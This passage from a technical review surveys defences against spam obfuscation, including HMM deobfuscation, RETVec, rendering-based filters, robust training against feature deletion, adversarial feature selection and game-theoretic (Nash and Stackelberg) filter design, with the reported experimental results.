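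"P1lls" is harder because "1" can stand for "i" or "l". A rule that always replaces "1" with "i" restores "p1lls" but turns "pi11s" into "piiis". Character rules also can't supply the missing letter in "pils" or distinguish the spaces in "p i l l s" from spaces between words.

A filter can also use patterns that match the likely disguises of one word. Lee and Ng (2005), in *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model*, tried patterns from a generator that SpamAssassin used, which missed 6 of 12 disguised words from real spam. Sørensen and Larsen (2008), in *WordAdjust*, built a program that cleans the text before SpamAssassin reads it. It handles Unicode lookalikes, scrambled letters and deliberate misspellings by searching for words that share short runs of letters. With runs of three, for example, "mortg3ge" shares "mor", "ort" and "rtg" with "mortgage". "P1lls" shares only "lls" with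 "pills", so short words are harder to match.

### Inferring the intended word

Lee and Ng treat the text as a garbled copy of what the spammer meant and look for the original that best explains it. Their hidden Markov model, a statistical model also used in speech recognition, stores a dictionary as a tree in which each letter is a state. Words that begin with the same letters share the states for those letters, so "actor" and "action" share their first three. The tree holds 45,475 words in 110,919 states.

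The model moves through a word letter by letter. At each step it can:

- move to the next letter and print a character for it, which may be a substitute;
- stay on the same letter and print an extra character;
- move to the next letter and print nothing.

The first of these explains "p1lls", the second "p-i-l-l-s" and the third "pils". The program then finds the most probable path:

P(intended letters | visible text) ∝ P(intended letters) × P(visible text | intended letters)

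The first factor on the right reflects how common the words are in email, and the second reflects how plausible the disguise is. "P1lls" could stand for "pills" or "polls". Suppose "polls" is twice as common, but spammers are 100 times as likely to write "1" for "i" as for "o". Then "pills" is 50 times as probable as "polls".

Lee and Ng had only 160 lines of hand-restored spam for training, too few to estimate every substitution separately. Their model therefore estimates how likely a substitution is from whether the two characters look or sound alike, so it can read "<" as "c" even if that substitution never appeared in the training data. Similarity mattered less than expected. The full model restored 93.8% of disguised words, compared with 93.1% for a version that checked only whether characters were identical and whether inserted ones were letters, digits or punctuation.

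That test used 606 other lines of real spam containing 849 disguised words, and the full model restored 796 of them. It restored about 96% of the words with inserted characters or misplaced spaces, and about 91% of those with substitutions or misspellings. The disguises came from spammers, so they had not been designed to suit the model. However, Lee and Ng did not run a spam filter on the restored text, so the experiment doesn't show how much more spam a filter would have caught.

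The model also processes each word without using the ones before it. In one mortgage advertisement, a garbled "we can guarantee" came out as "the cuban guarantee", a phrase that any model of English sentences would have given a low probability. The model handles only 70 characters, the basic English letters, digits and punctuation, so a filter would have to deal with Cyrillic letters and invisible characters first.

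### Using characters instead of whole words

A filter can also work without deciding which word is behind the disguise. Virus Bulletin's *Fighting spam with data compression models* (2006) describes a filter that predicts each character from the ones before it. If it has never seen "1" after "p", it falls back on shorter contexts and, if those fail, assumes that all characters are equally likely. The disguise makes the predictions around the "1" less accurate, but the filter can still use the rest of the text.

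*RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a newer method from Google that turns each word into a list of numbers for a neural network to classify. RETVec writes each character's Unicode number as 24 binary digits and keeps up to 16 characters per word, which gives 384 numbers. A small network then reduces these to 256. It was trained on pairs of versions of the same word to produce similar lists for both. The training words came from 157 languages, and a program altered most of the copies by deleting letters, inserting punctuation, swapping neighbouring characters, substituting homoglyphs and making similar changes.

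"P1lls" should therefore get nearly the same numbers as "pills", so the classifier can treat the two alike. But the training changed at most a quarter of a word's characters, or one character in "pills". "P-i-l-l-s" exceeds that with four extra characters, and "p i l l s" reaches RETVec as five separate words. Invisible characters can also push the end of a word past the 16-character limit, so deleting them first still helps.

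In the published robustness tests, a classifier sorted news articles by topic. With a random typo in every word, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.2% with RETVec, and from 91.8% to 51.5% with SentencePiece, a common method that splits words into frequent fragments. Deliberate changes lowered accuracy further. On 1,000 articles, three attack programs searched for the changes most likely to mislead a small neural classifier. Its average accuracy fell from 93.7% to 51.7% with RETVec, and from 89.8% to 25.8% with SentencePiece.

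RETVec was trained on the same general kinds of change as the attacks used, but not on changes chosen by an attacker. With the character codes alone, without the network trained on typos, accuracy under attack was still 50.6%. In this test, training on typos helped a great deal against random errors but hardly at all against errors an attacker chose.

Google (2023) reported that RETVec improved Gmail's spam detection rate by 38%, cut false positives by 19.4% and reduced the model's use of Google's AI chips by 83%. Bursztein and colleagues explain that, on Google's internal test mail, the new model caught 38% of the spam that the old one had missed. This raised the share of all spam caught by about 0.51 percentage points, at a false positive rate of 0.80%. The old model must therefore have caught about 98.7% of spam, and the new one about 99.2%. The figures cover all spam in the test, so they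 don't show how much of the gain came from disguised words.

### Reading what the screen shows

In *VBSF*, Hossary and Tomasin (2025) built a filter that renders each email as an image, as a mail program would, and extracts the words from it with text-recognition software. Naive Bayes and a decision tree classify those words, while a neural network classifies the whole image by its appearance. Logistic regression combines the three results.

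If the spammer has hidden characters inside "pills", the rendered image shows only "pills". A Cyrillic lookalike usually comes out as an ordinary letter too. But rendering alone doesn't restore "p1lls", because the image still shows the "1". The problem of pictures of text is also only partly solved because, as Bhowmick and Hazarika note, spammers distort the letters to defeat text recognition.

VBSF classified 98.3% of its test messages correctly. The data, from public collections, contained 4,009 legitimate messages and 3,800 spam messages. Hossary and Tomasin report a false positive rate of 1.2% and a false negative rate of 0.5%. These two rates and the accuracy add up to 100%, so the rates are apparently shares of all messages. If the test mail had the same mix as the full collection, the filter blocked about 2.3% of legitimate messages.

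Reading from the image raised naive Bayes's accuracy from 94% to 96%, and a support vector machine's from 80% to 96%. This is weak evidence about disguises, because Hossary and Tomasin altered only a few messages and mixed them in with the rest. Their tricks included putting HTML comments inside words, adding words and changing text size. They say most of the altered messages misled existing classifiers, but they don't report VBSF's accuracy on those messages separately. They also chose the tricks themselves, knowing how the filter worked. Some of the gain may come from removing markup, which also clutters the source of ordinary mail.

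The methods cover different disguises. The entries below follow from how each one works, not from a shared experiment.

| Disguise of "pills" | Normalization | Hidden Markov model | RETVec | Rendering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1lls | if the rule chooses "i" | usually | usually | no |
| p-i-l-l-s | yes | usually | less reliably | no |
| p i l l s | no | usually | no | no |
| pils | no | usually | less reliably | no |
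| Cyrillic lookalike | yes | no | usually | usually |
| Invisible character | yes | no | usually | yes |
| Hidden text between letters | no | only if short | only if short | yes |
| tablets | no | no | no | no |

Rendering a message and then running the hidden Markov model on the result would deal with most of these disguises, though not with synonyms.

### Spelling correction under attack

Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, measured a defence before and after attack. Their ordinary cleaning lowercases the text and removes punctuation, numbers and very common words. The fuller version also corrects spelling, making up to two single-character changes per word, and separates words that have been run together.

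The training set contained 24,000 phishing emails and 96,000 legitimate ones, and the test set contained 4,491 phishing and 22,458 legitimate emails from later periods. All the legitimate mail came from one company, Enron. Without an attack, correction raised the share of phishing caught by the neural network from 90.1% to 93.1%. It also lowered overall accuracy from 95.4% to 94.3%, because the share of legitimate mail blocked rose from about 3.6% to 5.5% (calculated from the published figures).

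Four attack programs then altered 498 phishing emails by inserting, deleting, swapping or replacing characters, and some also used homoglyphs. The programs had full access to the classifier. Kulal and colleagues applied the cleaning or correction to the successful attacks afterwards and classified them again. The table gives the share of all 498 emails that the neural network caught, assuming it went on catching those on which the attack had failed. (Some of the published counts for other classifiers don't add up.)

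| Attack | Ordinary cleaning: before it ran | Ordinary cleaning: after it ran | With correction: before it ran | With correction: after it ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | n/a | 87.3% | n/a |
| DeepWordBug | 28.5% | 40.2% | 4.6% | 78.1% |
| Pruthi | 86.7% | 87.1% | 77.1% | 82.5% |
| TextBugger | 36.7% | 59.8% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| The researchers' own | 36.9% | 49.2% | 10.6% | 78.9% |

Correction nearly doubled the share of spam caught under DeepWordBug and helped a lot against Kulal and colleagues' own attack. Against the other two attacks, the filter did slightly better without correction. Their headline figures look more favourable because they count only emails on which the attack succeeded. For DeepWordBug, those figures are 88.8% with correction and 18.2% without.

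The test also favoured the defence, because spelling correctors are made to undo small changes inside words, and the attack programs searched for weaknesses in the classifier without the corrector. A spammer who tested messages against the whole filter could keep only the disguises that got through. Disguises that lose information during cleaning might work. For example, if cleaning removes digits inside words along with other numbers, "p1lls" becomes "plls", which is one letter away from "pills", "polls" and "pulls".

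### Names, honest mistakes and computing time

A program that restores disguised words will also change some words that nobody disguised. Lee and Ng's model turned "Panasonic" into "pan sonic", "dieting" into "editing" and "Kournikova" into "our nikolai". Their test lines contained 3,956 undisguised words, and the model got 210 of them (5.3%) wrong, a count obtained by subtraction. Lee and Ng then added 26 states, one for each letter, so that the model could spell out words missing from its dictionary. This cut the errors to 145 but also lowered the share of disguised words it restored from 93.8% to 92.0%, partly because the model accepted some misspellings as new words.

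Lee and Ng thought such errors would rarely hurt a spam filter, because they never saw an innocent word turn into a spam word. But all their test lines came from spam, and legitimate mail has its own names and jargon. If a colleague writes "Order Pils", meaning the beer, the five-word filter scores the message 0.5 and delivers it. If a corrector changes "Pils" to "pills", the score rises to 2.5 and the filter blocks the message. Correcting typos can also help legitimate mail, since "meetng" gets the −1.2 weight of "meeting" only after the program corrects it.

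Other languages need more care. Every letter in the Russian word "сор" (litter) has a Latin lookalike, so a simple replacement table turns it into "cop". A filter can avoid this by replacing lookalikes only in words that mix alphabets. Some invisible characters also have legitimate uses, such as in Persian spelling. Kulal and colleagues translate foreign emails into English before correcting them, which adds another source of error, whereas RETVec can take words in any alphabet directly.

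The methods differ greatly in how much computing they need. Lee and Ng's first version processed about 10 characters per second, and dropping unlikely paths early raised this to 240. At that speed, a message of 2,400 characters takes ten seconds, and a million such messages would take one machine about 116 days. Lee, Jeong and Choi later reduced the computation in *Dynamically Weighted Hidden Markov Model for Spam Deobfuscation* by merging states that produce characters with the same probabilities. By contrast, RETVec cut the response time of Google's spam model by 30%. Hossary and Tomasin give no timings for VBSF, which has to render every message as an image and run text recognition on it.

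### Keeping the disguise as evidence

Restoring "p1lls" to "pills" throws away the evidence in the odd spelling, though that evidence isn't enough by itself. Lee and Ng trained logistic regression to recognize disguised lines from features such as the number of odd characters and unknown words. It was right 70% of the time on a test where guessing would get 50%. Comparing two hidden Markov models, one for disguised text and one for normal text, raised this to 84%. Ordinary mail also contains typos, emoticons, strange web addresses and signatures, which a program can mistake for disguises.

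A filter can keep both the recovered word and the disguise as evidence by adding features instead of replacing the text. The patent *Email analysis using fuzzy matching of text* (2010) claims a similar method that restores disguised words and measures how much the message's characters appear to be used as a disguise.

In the five-word filter, whenever the program restored "pills", it would set that word's feature to 1 and also set a new feature, "contains a disguised word", to 1. If 10% of spam and 1% of legitimate messages have the new feature, its naive Bayes weight is about 2.4. "Order ch3ap p1lls" then scores 4.0 for the restored words plus 2.4 for the disguise, or 6.4, so the spammer would have got a lower spam score by leaving the words undisguised.

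The same rule would penalize the beer order twice, raising its score to 4.9. The filter therefore needs to record what kind of change it undid. A missing letter is a common typo and should get a weight near zero, while a Cyrillic letter inside an English word is rarely an accident. The filter can also keep "pils" as a separate token and give "pills" a smaller weight when it inferred the word than when the sender wrote it.

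A filter that renders the message can compare the words in the source with those on the screen, as Betts and colleagues did to find concealed text, and use the difference as a feature. Newsletters that hide one of their two layouts would also trigger this feature, so the filter has to learn its weight from training data that includes such legitimate mail. RETVec preserves some evidence of the disguise without an extra feature, because it gives "p1lls" and "pills" similar but not identical numbers. But its training pushes those numbers together, so a designer who wants the classifier to detect the disguise may still do better to record it separately.

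## Can training keep a filter from relying on a few telling words?

Some disguises will get past any program that tries to undo them, so a filter also has to judge messages whose telling words are missing. How much a missing word matters depends on how the filter divides its weights. The five-word filter gives "order" a weight of 0.5, "cheap" 1.5 and "pills" 2.0, and blocks messages that score above 1.0. Suppose a second filter gives each of these three words the same weight, 1.33. "Order cheap pills" scores 4.0 in both filters, but disguises do less damage in the second:

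| Words the spammer disguises | Score with the original weights | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| "pills" | 2.0 | 2.67 |
| "cheap" and "pills" | 0.5 | 1.33 |

With equal weights, the spammer has to disguise all three words instead of two.

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, designed FDROP, a training method that spreads the weight in this way. It assumes an opponent who sets K features to zero in every training message, choosing the ones whose loss does the most damage. The program then looks for the weights that perform best under those deletions. Besides spam, they had in mind other cases where features disappear after training, as when a camera's pixels fail or a topical word such as "hurricane" stops appearing in the mail.

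### What the opponent deletes

FDROP starts from the hinge loss, the measure of error that an SVM minimizes. Let y be +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, and let g(x) be the message's score minus the threshold. The loss is

max(0, 1 − y·g(x))

The loss is zero if the message is on the correct side of the threshold by at least 1. Otherwise, it grows steadily as the message moves towards the threshold and past it. "Order cheap pills" is 3.0 above the threshold, so its loss is zero in both filters.

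The opponent can easily find the deletions that make the loss as large as possible. The score is a sum, so deleting word i takes away y·wᵢ·xᵢ whichever other words the opponent deletes. The opponent can therefore rank the words by this amount and delete the top K. Dalvi and colleagues' minimum-cost camouflage was harder to find because changes could have different costs, while here each deletion counts as one.

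If s is the sum of the K largest contributions, the loss after the deletions is

max(0, 1 − y·g(x) + s)

With K = 2, the opponent deletes "cheap" and "pills". Under the original weights, s is 3.5, so the loss is 1 − 3.0 + 3.5 = 1.5. Under equal weights, s is 2.67, and the loss is 0.67. The ordinary hinge loss on this message is the same for both filters, but the worst-case loss is lower with equal weights.

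FDROP chooses the weights that minimize

½ Σ wᵢ² + C × (sum of the worst-case losses over all training messages)

The first term keeps the weights small, as in an ordinary SVM, and the constant C sets how much the losses count against it.

### Turning the game into one optimization problem

The opponent's best deletions change whenever the weights change, so the program can't compute them once before training. Including a separate constraint for every possible set of deletions would be impractical, because there are about 43 billion ways to delete 10 features out of 57. Globerson and Roweis avoid listing them all by using duality, a standard result that lets them replace a linear maximization problem with a minimization problem that has the same answer.

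They first let the opponent delete fractions of a word. This doesn't help the opponent, who still does best by spending the whole allowance on the words that contribute most. Duality then says that s is the smallest possible value of

K·z + Σ vᵢ, subject to vᵢ ≥ 0 and z + vᵢ ≥ y·wᵢ·xᵢ for every word i

We can read z as a fixed amount for each deletion and vᵢ as an extra amount for word i. Their sum must be at least what word i contributes. No K words can then contribute more than Kz plus the sum of all the vᵢ, so this total is never below s.

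In the example, the contributions are 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5, and K is 2. A flat charge of 1.0 requires surcharges of 1.0 for "pills" and 0.5 for "cheap". The total is 2 × 1.0 + 1.5 = 3.5, which equals s. A flat charge of 2.0 requires no surcharges but gives a total of 4.0. A flat charge of zero also gives 4.0, all of it from surcharges.

Both parts of the problem are now minimizations, so they can be combined into a single minimization over the weights, charges and surcharges. The result is a quadratic program (the quantity to minimize has squared terms and the constraints are linear), which standard software can solve. It is much larger than the SVM's problem because every feature of every training message has its own surcharge. With 50 messages and 57 features, there are 2,850 surcharges, while an SVM needs about 107 variables in all. Globerson and Roweis considered the method feasible for roughly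 a thousand messages and a thousand features.

The solution also shows why the weights even out. An ordinary SVM's weights are a weighted sum of the training messages, with legitimate messages subtracted. In FDROP, each message enters this sum without the features that the opponent deletes. As long as "pills" is the strongest word in a spam message, the opponent deletes it, so that message doesn't raise the word's weight. The weight therefore tends to fall until "pills" ties with other words, and the opponent can then split the deletions among them.

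Unlike a real spammer, FDROP's opponent deletes words from legitimate mail as well as from spam, and it never adds words. Training against deletions from legitimate mail may also spread the negative weights across more words, so that adding any one good word would help a spammer less, but Globerson and Roweis didn't test this.

They also considered an opponent who has to delete the same K features from every message, as when a product name disappears from spam altogether. This opponent is weaker but harder to plan for, because whether a word is worth deleting depends on all the messages at once. The only method they offer is to try every set of K words.

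### Tests with random deletions

Globerson and Roweis compared FDROP with a linear SVM on MNIST digits, the public Spambase collection and mail from one author's mailbox. They trained on intact data and deleted features only from the test data.

| Data | Training set | Features | Features deleted in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two digits at a time | 50 images of each digit | 784 pixels | 0 to 150 |
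| Spambase: 4,601 emails, 39.4% spam | 50 emails | 57, mostly word counts | 0 to 50 |
| Private mailbox: 5,000 emails, 40% spam | 50 emails | 185 words | 0 to 50 |

Each test set had 300 examples, and a separate holdout set of 200 was used to choose the settings. The digit experiments used the 12 pairs on which an SVM had an error rate above 5%, such as 4 and 9 or 3 and 5, and each experiment was repeated on 20 random samples. Both methods made more errors as pixels were removed, but FDROP's error rate rose less.

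On Spambase, FDROP made fewer errors than the SVM even when no words were missing. Globerson and Roweis suggest that the SVM overfitted its 50 training messages, or that the mail had changed over time. On the private mailbox, FDROP made fewer errors with up to 20 words deleted. Beyond that, both methods had an error rate of about 40%, no better than delivering every message.

These experiments deleted test features at random, so they do not test the attack that FDROP prepares for. A spammer would disguise "pills" first, while random deletion is just as likely to remove "order". Globerson and Roweis illustrate the difference with pictures from training, in which the opponent makes a five look much like a three by deleting 50 well-chosen pixels.

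They also chose K separately for each deletion level, using holdout data with the same number of deletions. For example, K = 25 worked best for telling 4 from 7 with 50 pixels missing. The best K is lower than the number of deletions because a random deletion does less harm than a chosen one. The SVM's settings came from the same holdout data, so the comparison is fair, but a real designer doesn't know in advance how many words spammers will disguise. The spam holdout set was also four times as large as the training set. Someone with 250 labelled messages would normally train on most of them, which would probably reduce the SVM's overfitting.

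If deletions are random, it makes more sense to train for random deletions. Van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014) did this in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* by minimizing the average loss over all possible deletions instead of the worst-case loss. Their formulas give the same result as training on infinitely many damaged copies of the data, without creating them. They trained on all 60,000 MNIST training images, covering all ten digits. With half the pixels missing, their method cut the error rate of logistic regression by 60%. It also beat FDROP at every deletion level, and they called FDROP's gain over the plain hinge loss "relatively modest".

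*Dropout Training for Support Vector Machines* (2014) likewise found that an SVM trained on random deletions beat FDROP on MNIST once more than 10% of the pixels were missing. Van der Maaten and colleagues concluded that preparing for the average case is better in this setting. The conclusion is sound for failing pixels but doesn't apply to spammers, who choose which words to disguise.

### Limiting the largest weight

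A simpler way to spread the weight is to forbid large weights. If no weight is bigger than M in either direction, n changes to the words of a message can lower its score by at most n × M. "Order cheap pills" is 3.0 above the threshold. If the largest weight is 2.0, the spammer needs at least two changes, since 3.0/2.0 = 1.5. If the largest weight is 1.33, the spammer needs at least three, since 3.0/1.33 is about 2.3. FDROP considers only deleted words, but this limit also covers added ones, since adding "meeting" can't lower the score by more than M either.

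In *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* (2008), Dekel and Shamir combined such a limit with an opponent like FDROP's. They argue that the usual penalties on weights leave a classifier exposed. An SVM penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which still allows one large weight alongside many small ones. Other methods penalize the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many of them to zero. The resulting sparse classifier uses only a few features, so it is fast and easy to interpret, but a spammer has fewer words to disguise.

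Dekel and Shamir demonstrated the danger of relying on a few features, using artificial data with 1,000 examples and 20 useful features. They flipped 20% of the labels at random, then added two features that each gave the label. An SVM made no errors when one of these was missing from the test data. When both were missing, its error rate was 47.7%, almost as bad as guessing, because it had put nearly all its weight on them. Dekel and Shamir's method had an error rate of 22% in the same test, close to the 20% that the flipped labels make unavoidable. However, they had in advance assigned these two features ten times the value of the others.

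In Dekel and Shamir's method, the designer gives each feature a value, and the opponent may delete any set of features whose total value is at most N. Training requires the classifier to be more confident when the opponent deletes less. Listing every set of deletions would again be impossible, so Dekel and Shamir also use duality to get a problem of manageable size, this time a linear program. The answer is exact if every feature has a value of 0 or 1, and approximate otherwise.

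They also give a faster version that goes through the training messages one at a time. It deletes the most damaging features from a message, adjusts the remaining weights if the loss is above zero, and then cuts back any weight that exceeds the limit. The final classifier uses the average of the weights from all steps.

Dekel and Shamir first repeated Globerson and Roweis's random-deletion tests on Spambase and on the digits 4 and 7, also with 50 training examples. Their linear program clearly outperformed both FDROP and the SVM. They then simulated an opponent who knew the classifier and deleted the most valuable features first, and both of their methods again did much better than the SVM. On Spambase, the random tests went up to 50 deletions, while the targeted tests with equally valued features stopped at about six.

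The 2008 paper didn't include FDROP in the tests with chosen deletions. Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009) added a faster version of it to those tests in a longer paper with the same title. On Spambase, all the robust methods beat the SVM, but the new ones did no better than FDROP. This result is the best evidence that FDROP helps against the kind of opponent it was designed for, and it qualifies the earlier claim of a considerable improvement, at least for spam.

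The new methods clearly beat FDROP on two collections of handwritten digits. Dekel and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. Neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, so a classifier can make up for a lost pixel in many ways. Spambase has only 57 features, and they overlap less, which leaves less room for improvement.

The MNIST result also depends on giving informative pixels higher values, so that deleting them uses up more of the opponent's allowance. When every pixel had the same value, even a small allowance let the opponent defeat all the classifiers. Higher values for important pixels may be reasonable for a camera, because a designer could install more reliable sensors there. They are hard to justify for words in spam, where disguising "pills" is no more work than disguising "order". On Spambase, the calculated values were nearly equal, so this problem hardly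 affects the spam results.

Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, explain why a limit on the largest weight suits this kind of attack. They use an earlier result about SVMs, which says that training against the worst possible changes to the data is equivalent to ordinary training with a particular penalty on the weights. The right penalty depends on what limits the opponent:

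| Limit on the opponent | Matching penalty | Resulting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Total amount of change, which favours altering a few features | Largest absolute weight | Even |
| Straight-line distance between the original and altered versions | Sum of squares, as in a standard SVM | Neither especially even nor sparse |
| Largest change to any one feature | Sum of absolute weights | Sparse |

The first row fits a spammer who wants to alter as few words as possible. The second row fits an attacker who can change every pixel of an image slightly. In an example with one handwritten digit, the standard SVM resisted that attack better than the version with even weights. A spammer can't make such slight changes to a feature that is either 0 or 1.

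Demontis and colleagues tested the theory on the TREC 2007 mail, with 200 words as features and 500 training messages. The simulated spammer knew the filter and could add or remove words. As the number of altered words grew, the SVM that penalized its largest weight lost accuracy most slowly. They also combined that penalty with the one that produces sparse weights, which gave reasonable protection while using far fewer words. This could matter on phones and other small devices, where every extra weight takes up memory and computing time.

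### Choosing words that make evasion harder

Filters often discard most words before training, because a small vocabulary is faster and can be just as accurate on ordinary mail. But if the designer keeps only the most informative words, the spammer has fewer words to alter, and more synonyms fall outside the vocabulary. Globerson and Roweis noticed the same conflict, since the features that FDROP's opponent deletes are largely the ones that feature selection would keep. In their first trials, choosing the features that the opponent deletes worked about as well as a standard selection method.

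*Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, by Zhang and colleagues, keeps the small vocabulary but changes how the program chooses it. Their method looks for the set of words that maximizes

accuracy + λ × hardness of evasion

Hardness of evasion is the smallest number of words a spammer has to change to get a message through, averaged over the spam. The program scores each vocabulary by adding the filter's accuracy to its hardness of evasion, with a constant λ setting how much hardness counts relative to accuracy. It starts with no words, tries adding each available word in turn, trains and attacks a filter each time, and keeps the word that gives the best score. It repeats this until the vocabulary is the required size.

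They tested the method on TREC 2007 mail with a linear SVM. From more than 20,000 words they first kept the 500 most informative, then chose subsets of these using either ordinary selection or their own method. Each of the five runs used 2,500 messages for training and 2,500 for testing. They simulated one spammer who knew the whole filter and another who knew only which words it used and trained a substitute filter on 500 messages. Both could change up to 20 words per message, by disguising spam words or adding words common in legitimate mail.

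Zhang and colleagues report results for vocabularies of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, with each filter set to block 1% of legitimate mail. Under attack by either spammer, their method always caught significantly more spam than ordinary selection. But a spammer who could change 20 words got past the filter almost every time, even when working from the substitute.

Evenly spread weights may not be enough to make a filter hard to evade. In the same study, Zhang and colleagues trained 200 linear filters on different samples of mail and found almost no correlation between how even a filter's weights were and how hard it was to evade. They suggest that evenness is a poor measure because it leaves out the messages themselves.

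The running example shows how this can happen. If "order", "cheap" and "pills" each had a weight of 0.4, the weights would be even, but "Order cheap pills" would score only 1.2. Disguising one word would lower the score to 0.8 and get the message through. With equal weights of 1.33, the spammer would have to disguise all three words. Spreading the weight helps only if spam also scores well above the threshold, which is why FDROP and Dekel and Shamir's method train for a margin that survives the deletions. The 200 filters came from ordinary training, so the experiment doesn't show that methods like these fail. It does mean that designers should measure a filter's resistance by attacking it instead of inspecting its weights.

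Zhang and colleagues compared their method only with ordinary selection, so it isn't clear whether choosing words carefully works better than keeping all of them and limiting the weights. A designer could probably do both, since their method chooses the words and an ordinary SVM then sets the weights.

### The price when nobody attacks

The filter with equal weights blocks more legitimate mail. A colleague's beer order, "Order Pils", scores 1.33 instead of 0.5, so the filter blocks it. Raising the threshold to 1.5 would let it through, but would also let through "Order cheap pills" with the last two words disguised. The filter recognizes only the word "order" in each message, so it can't block the spam without also blocking the beer order. A larger vocabulary reduces the problem when the rest of the message contains other useful words.

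The experiments suggest that this kind of training can cause only a few extra errors on intact mail, but most of them don't measure the increase well. FDROP made fewer errors than the SVM on intact Spambase mail, but Globerson and Roweis had chosen K for that test using intact holdout data. A designer who expects an attack would choose a larger K, so the relevant measure is how many extra errors that filter makes on intact mail. Their results also combine both kinds of error into one rate, so they don't show whether the filter blocked more legitimate mail.

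Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence, because they tested the same selected words with and without an attack. When choosing λ, they accepted a loss of at most one percentage point in the share of spam caught. Without an attack, ordinary selection sometimes did slightly better than theirs on the test mail, but the difference was not statistically significant. A small loss could easily go undetected in five runs. Still, the loss was far smaller than with Fleshman and colleagues' ban on negative weights, though careful selection lacks the ban's guarantee against added words.

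Training this way takes much longer. To choose 100 words out of 500, Zhang and colleagues' program considers 45,050 candidate vocabularies. With five-fold cross-validation, it trains and attacks more than 225,000 filters, even before it tunes the SVM's settings. Zhang and colleagues argue that this may be acceptable because feature selection usually happens before the filter goes into use. Retraining a filter often to keep up with spammers leaves less time for feature selection. Dekel and colleagues needed a server with 16 gigabytes of memory to run their linear program on the MNIST digits, and they recommend the version that processes one example at a time as more practical.

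## What happens when spammers and filters keep adapting to each other?

FDROP and similar methods are designed for an opponent who only wants to do damage. Spammers want their mail delivered and read, so they respond to whatever filter is in use, and the filter's designer then responds to them. When Dalvi and colleagues simulated several rounds, the two sides kept alternating between the same moves. Later researchers looked for a filter that would still be a good choice after the spammer responded.

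An invented example shows why it matters who moves first. The designer can use "meeting" as evidence of legitimate mail or ignore it, and the spammer can pad messages with "meeting" or not. These are the filter's errors per 100 messages:

| | Spammer doesn't pad | Spammer pads |
|---|---|---|
| Filter uses "meeting" | 2 | 10 |
| Filter ignores "meeting" | 5 | 5 |

Padding takes some effort, so the spammer pads only if doing so gets more mail through. If both sides choose at the same time, the game has no Nash equilibrium unless they choose at random. When the filter uses the word, the spammer pads, so the designer does better to ignore the word. Padding then becomes pointless, and once the spammer stops, the designer does better to use the word again.

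If the designer has to commit to a filter first and the spammer can see it, the designer should ignore the word, because using it leads to 10 errors and ignoring it leads to 5. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, with the designer as leader and the spammer as follower.

### Both sides commit at once

*Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) studies the first kind of game. In its version, weights and messages can change by small amounts, so the two sides can settle on intermediate choices. For example, the filter might give "meeting" a small negative weight while the spammer adds a little padding.

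They show when such a game has exactly one equilibrium. Uniqueness matters because with two equilibria, each side might play its part of a different one, and both could then do arbitrarily badly. The game is guaranteed to have exactly one equilibrium if the penalties on large weights and on large changes to messages are, together, strong enough. (Kanzow found an error in an earlier proof, in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* by Brückner and Scheffer (2009).) In practice, the program still reached the same equilibrium from different starting points when the penalties were four times too weak to meet this condition, and problems appeared only when they were eight times too weak.

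The Nash filter is the right choice only if both sides know each other's objectives, both act rationally, and the spammer can't examine the filter before writing the spam. The last condition fails if the spammer can send test messages.

### The filter comes first

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, assume that the spammer can examine the filter. The designer's problem is then

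minimize over w: max F(w, X′), over all X′ in S(w)

S(w) = the altered messages X′ that minimize f(w, X′)

Here w stands for the filter's weights and F for its loss on the altered mail. The spammer's loss f penalizes both being blocked and changing messages. S(w) is therefore the spammer's best response to the filter, and the "max" applies when several responses are equally good.

This is a bilevel problem, one optimization problem inside another. Evaluating a set of weights requires computing how the spammer would respond to them, and a tiny change in the weights can change that response abruptly. With a threshold of 1.0, a spammer can send a message that scores 0.99 unchanged. If the designer raises the weight of one word in it by 0.02, the spammer has to disguise a whole word. Methods that improve the weights in small steps have no slope to follow at such a jump. Even when both players'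 objectives and constraints are linear, no known algorithm solves every bilevel problem quickly.

Brückner and Scheffer get around this by letting the spammer change each feature by any amount, at a cost that grows with the square of the distance. There is then only one best response, which is to move each message directly against the weights:

x′ = x − t·w

The amount t depends on the message and on how easily the spammer can change it. Substituting this formula into the designer's problem leaves a single optimization problem, and standard software can find at least a local optimum.

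In the simplest version, the spammer's loss rises in proportion to the score. This produces an SVM with uneven margins, whose targets are at least 1 + κ above the threshold for spam but only 1 − κ below it for legitimate mail. The easier it is for spammers to change their messages, the larger κ becomes. A larger margin for spam makes sense because spam is the mail most likely to change. But the method is somewhat unrealistic because it allows partial changes to features that can only be 0 or 1.

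Both game models also allow for cases where the spammer's gain is not the filter's loss. For example, a spammer who makes money from stolen account details has no interest in getting legitimate mail blocked.

### Results on later mail

Both studies used the same four collections:

| Collection | Emails | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Mail from an email provider | 169,612 | 2007–2010 |
| Public mailing lists, with spam from a spam trap | 128,117 | 1999–2006 |
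| The researchers' own mail and newsletters | 108,178 | 2005–2010 |
| TREC 2007 | 75,496 | April–July 2007 |

In the 2011 study, Brückner and Scheffer trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest 4,000. They tested it on the remaining mail in order of arrival, divided into 20 blocks, and repeated this with 20 training samples. They scored the filters by F-measure, which combines the share of blocked mail that was spam with the share of spam that was blocked. The 2012 study used much the same procedure. The four collections gave 80 blocks on which to compare any two filters. The table shows the number of statistically significant wins and losses.

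| Filter | Against ordinary SVM | Against logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg, logistic cost (2011) | 69–6 | 57–5 |
| Stackelberg, proportional cost (2011) | 54–6 | 48–6 |
| Stackelberg, purely destructive spammer (2011) | 50–8 | 29–0 |
| Nash logistic regression (2011) | 72–0 | 72–0 |
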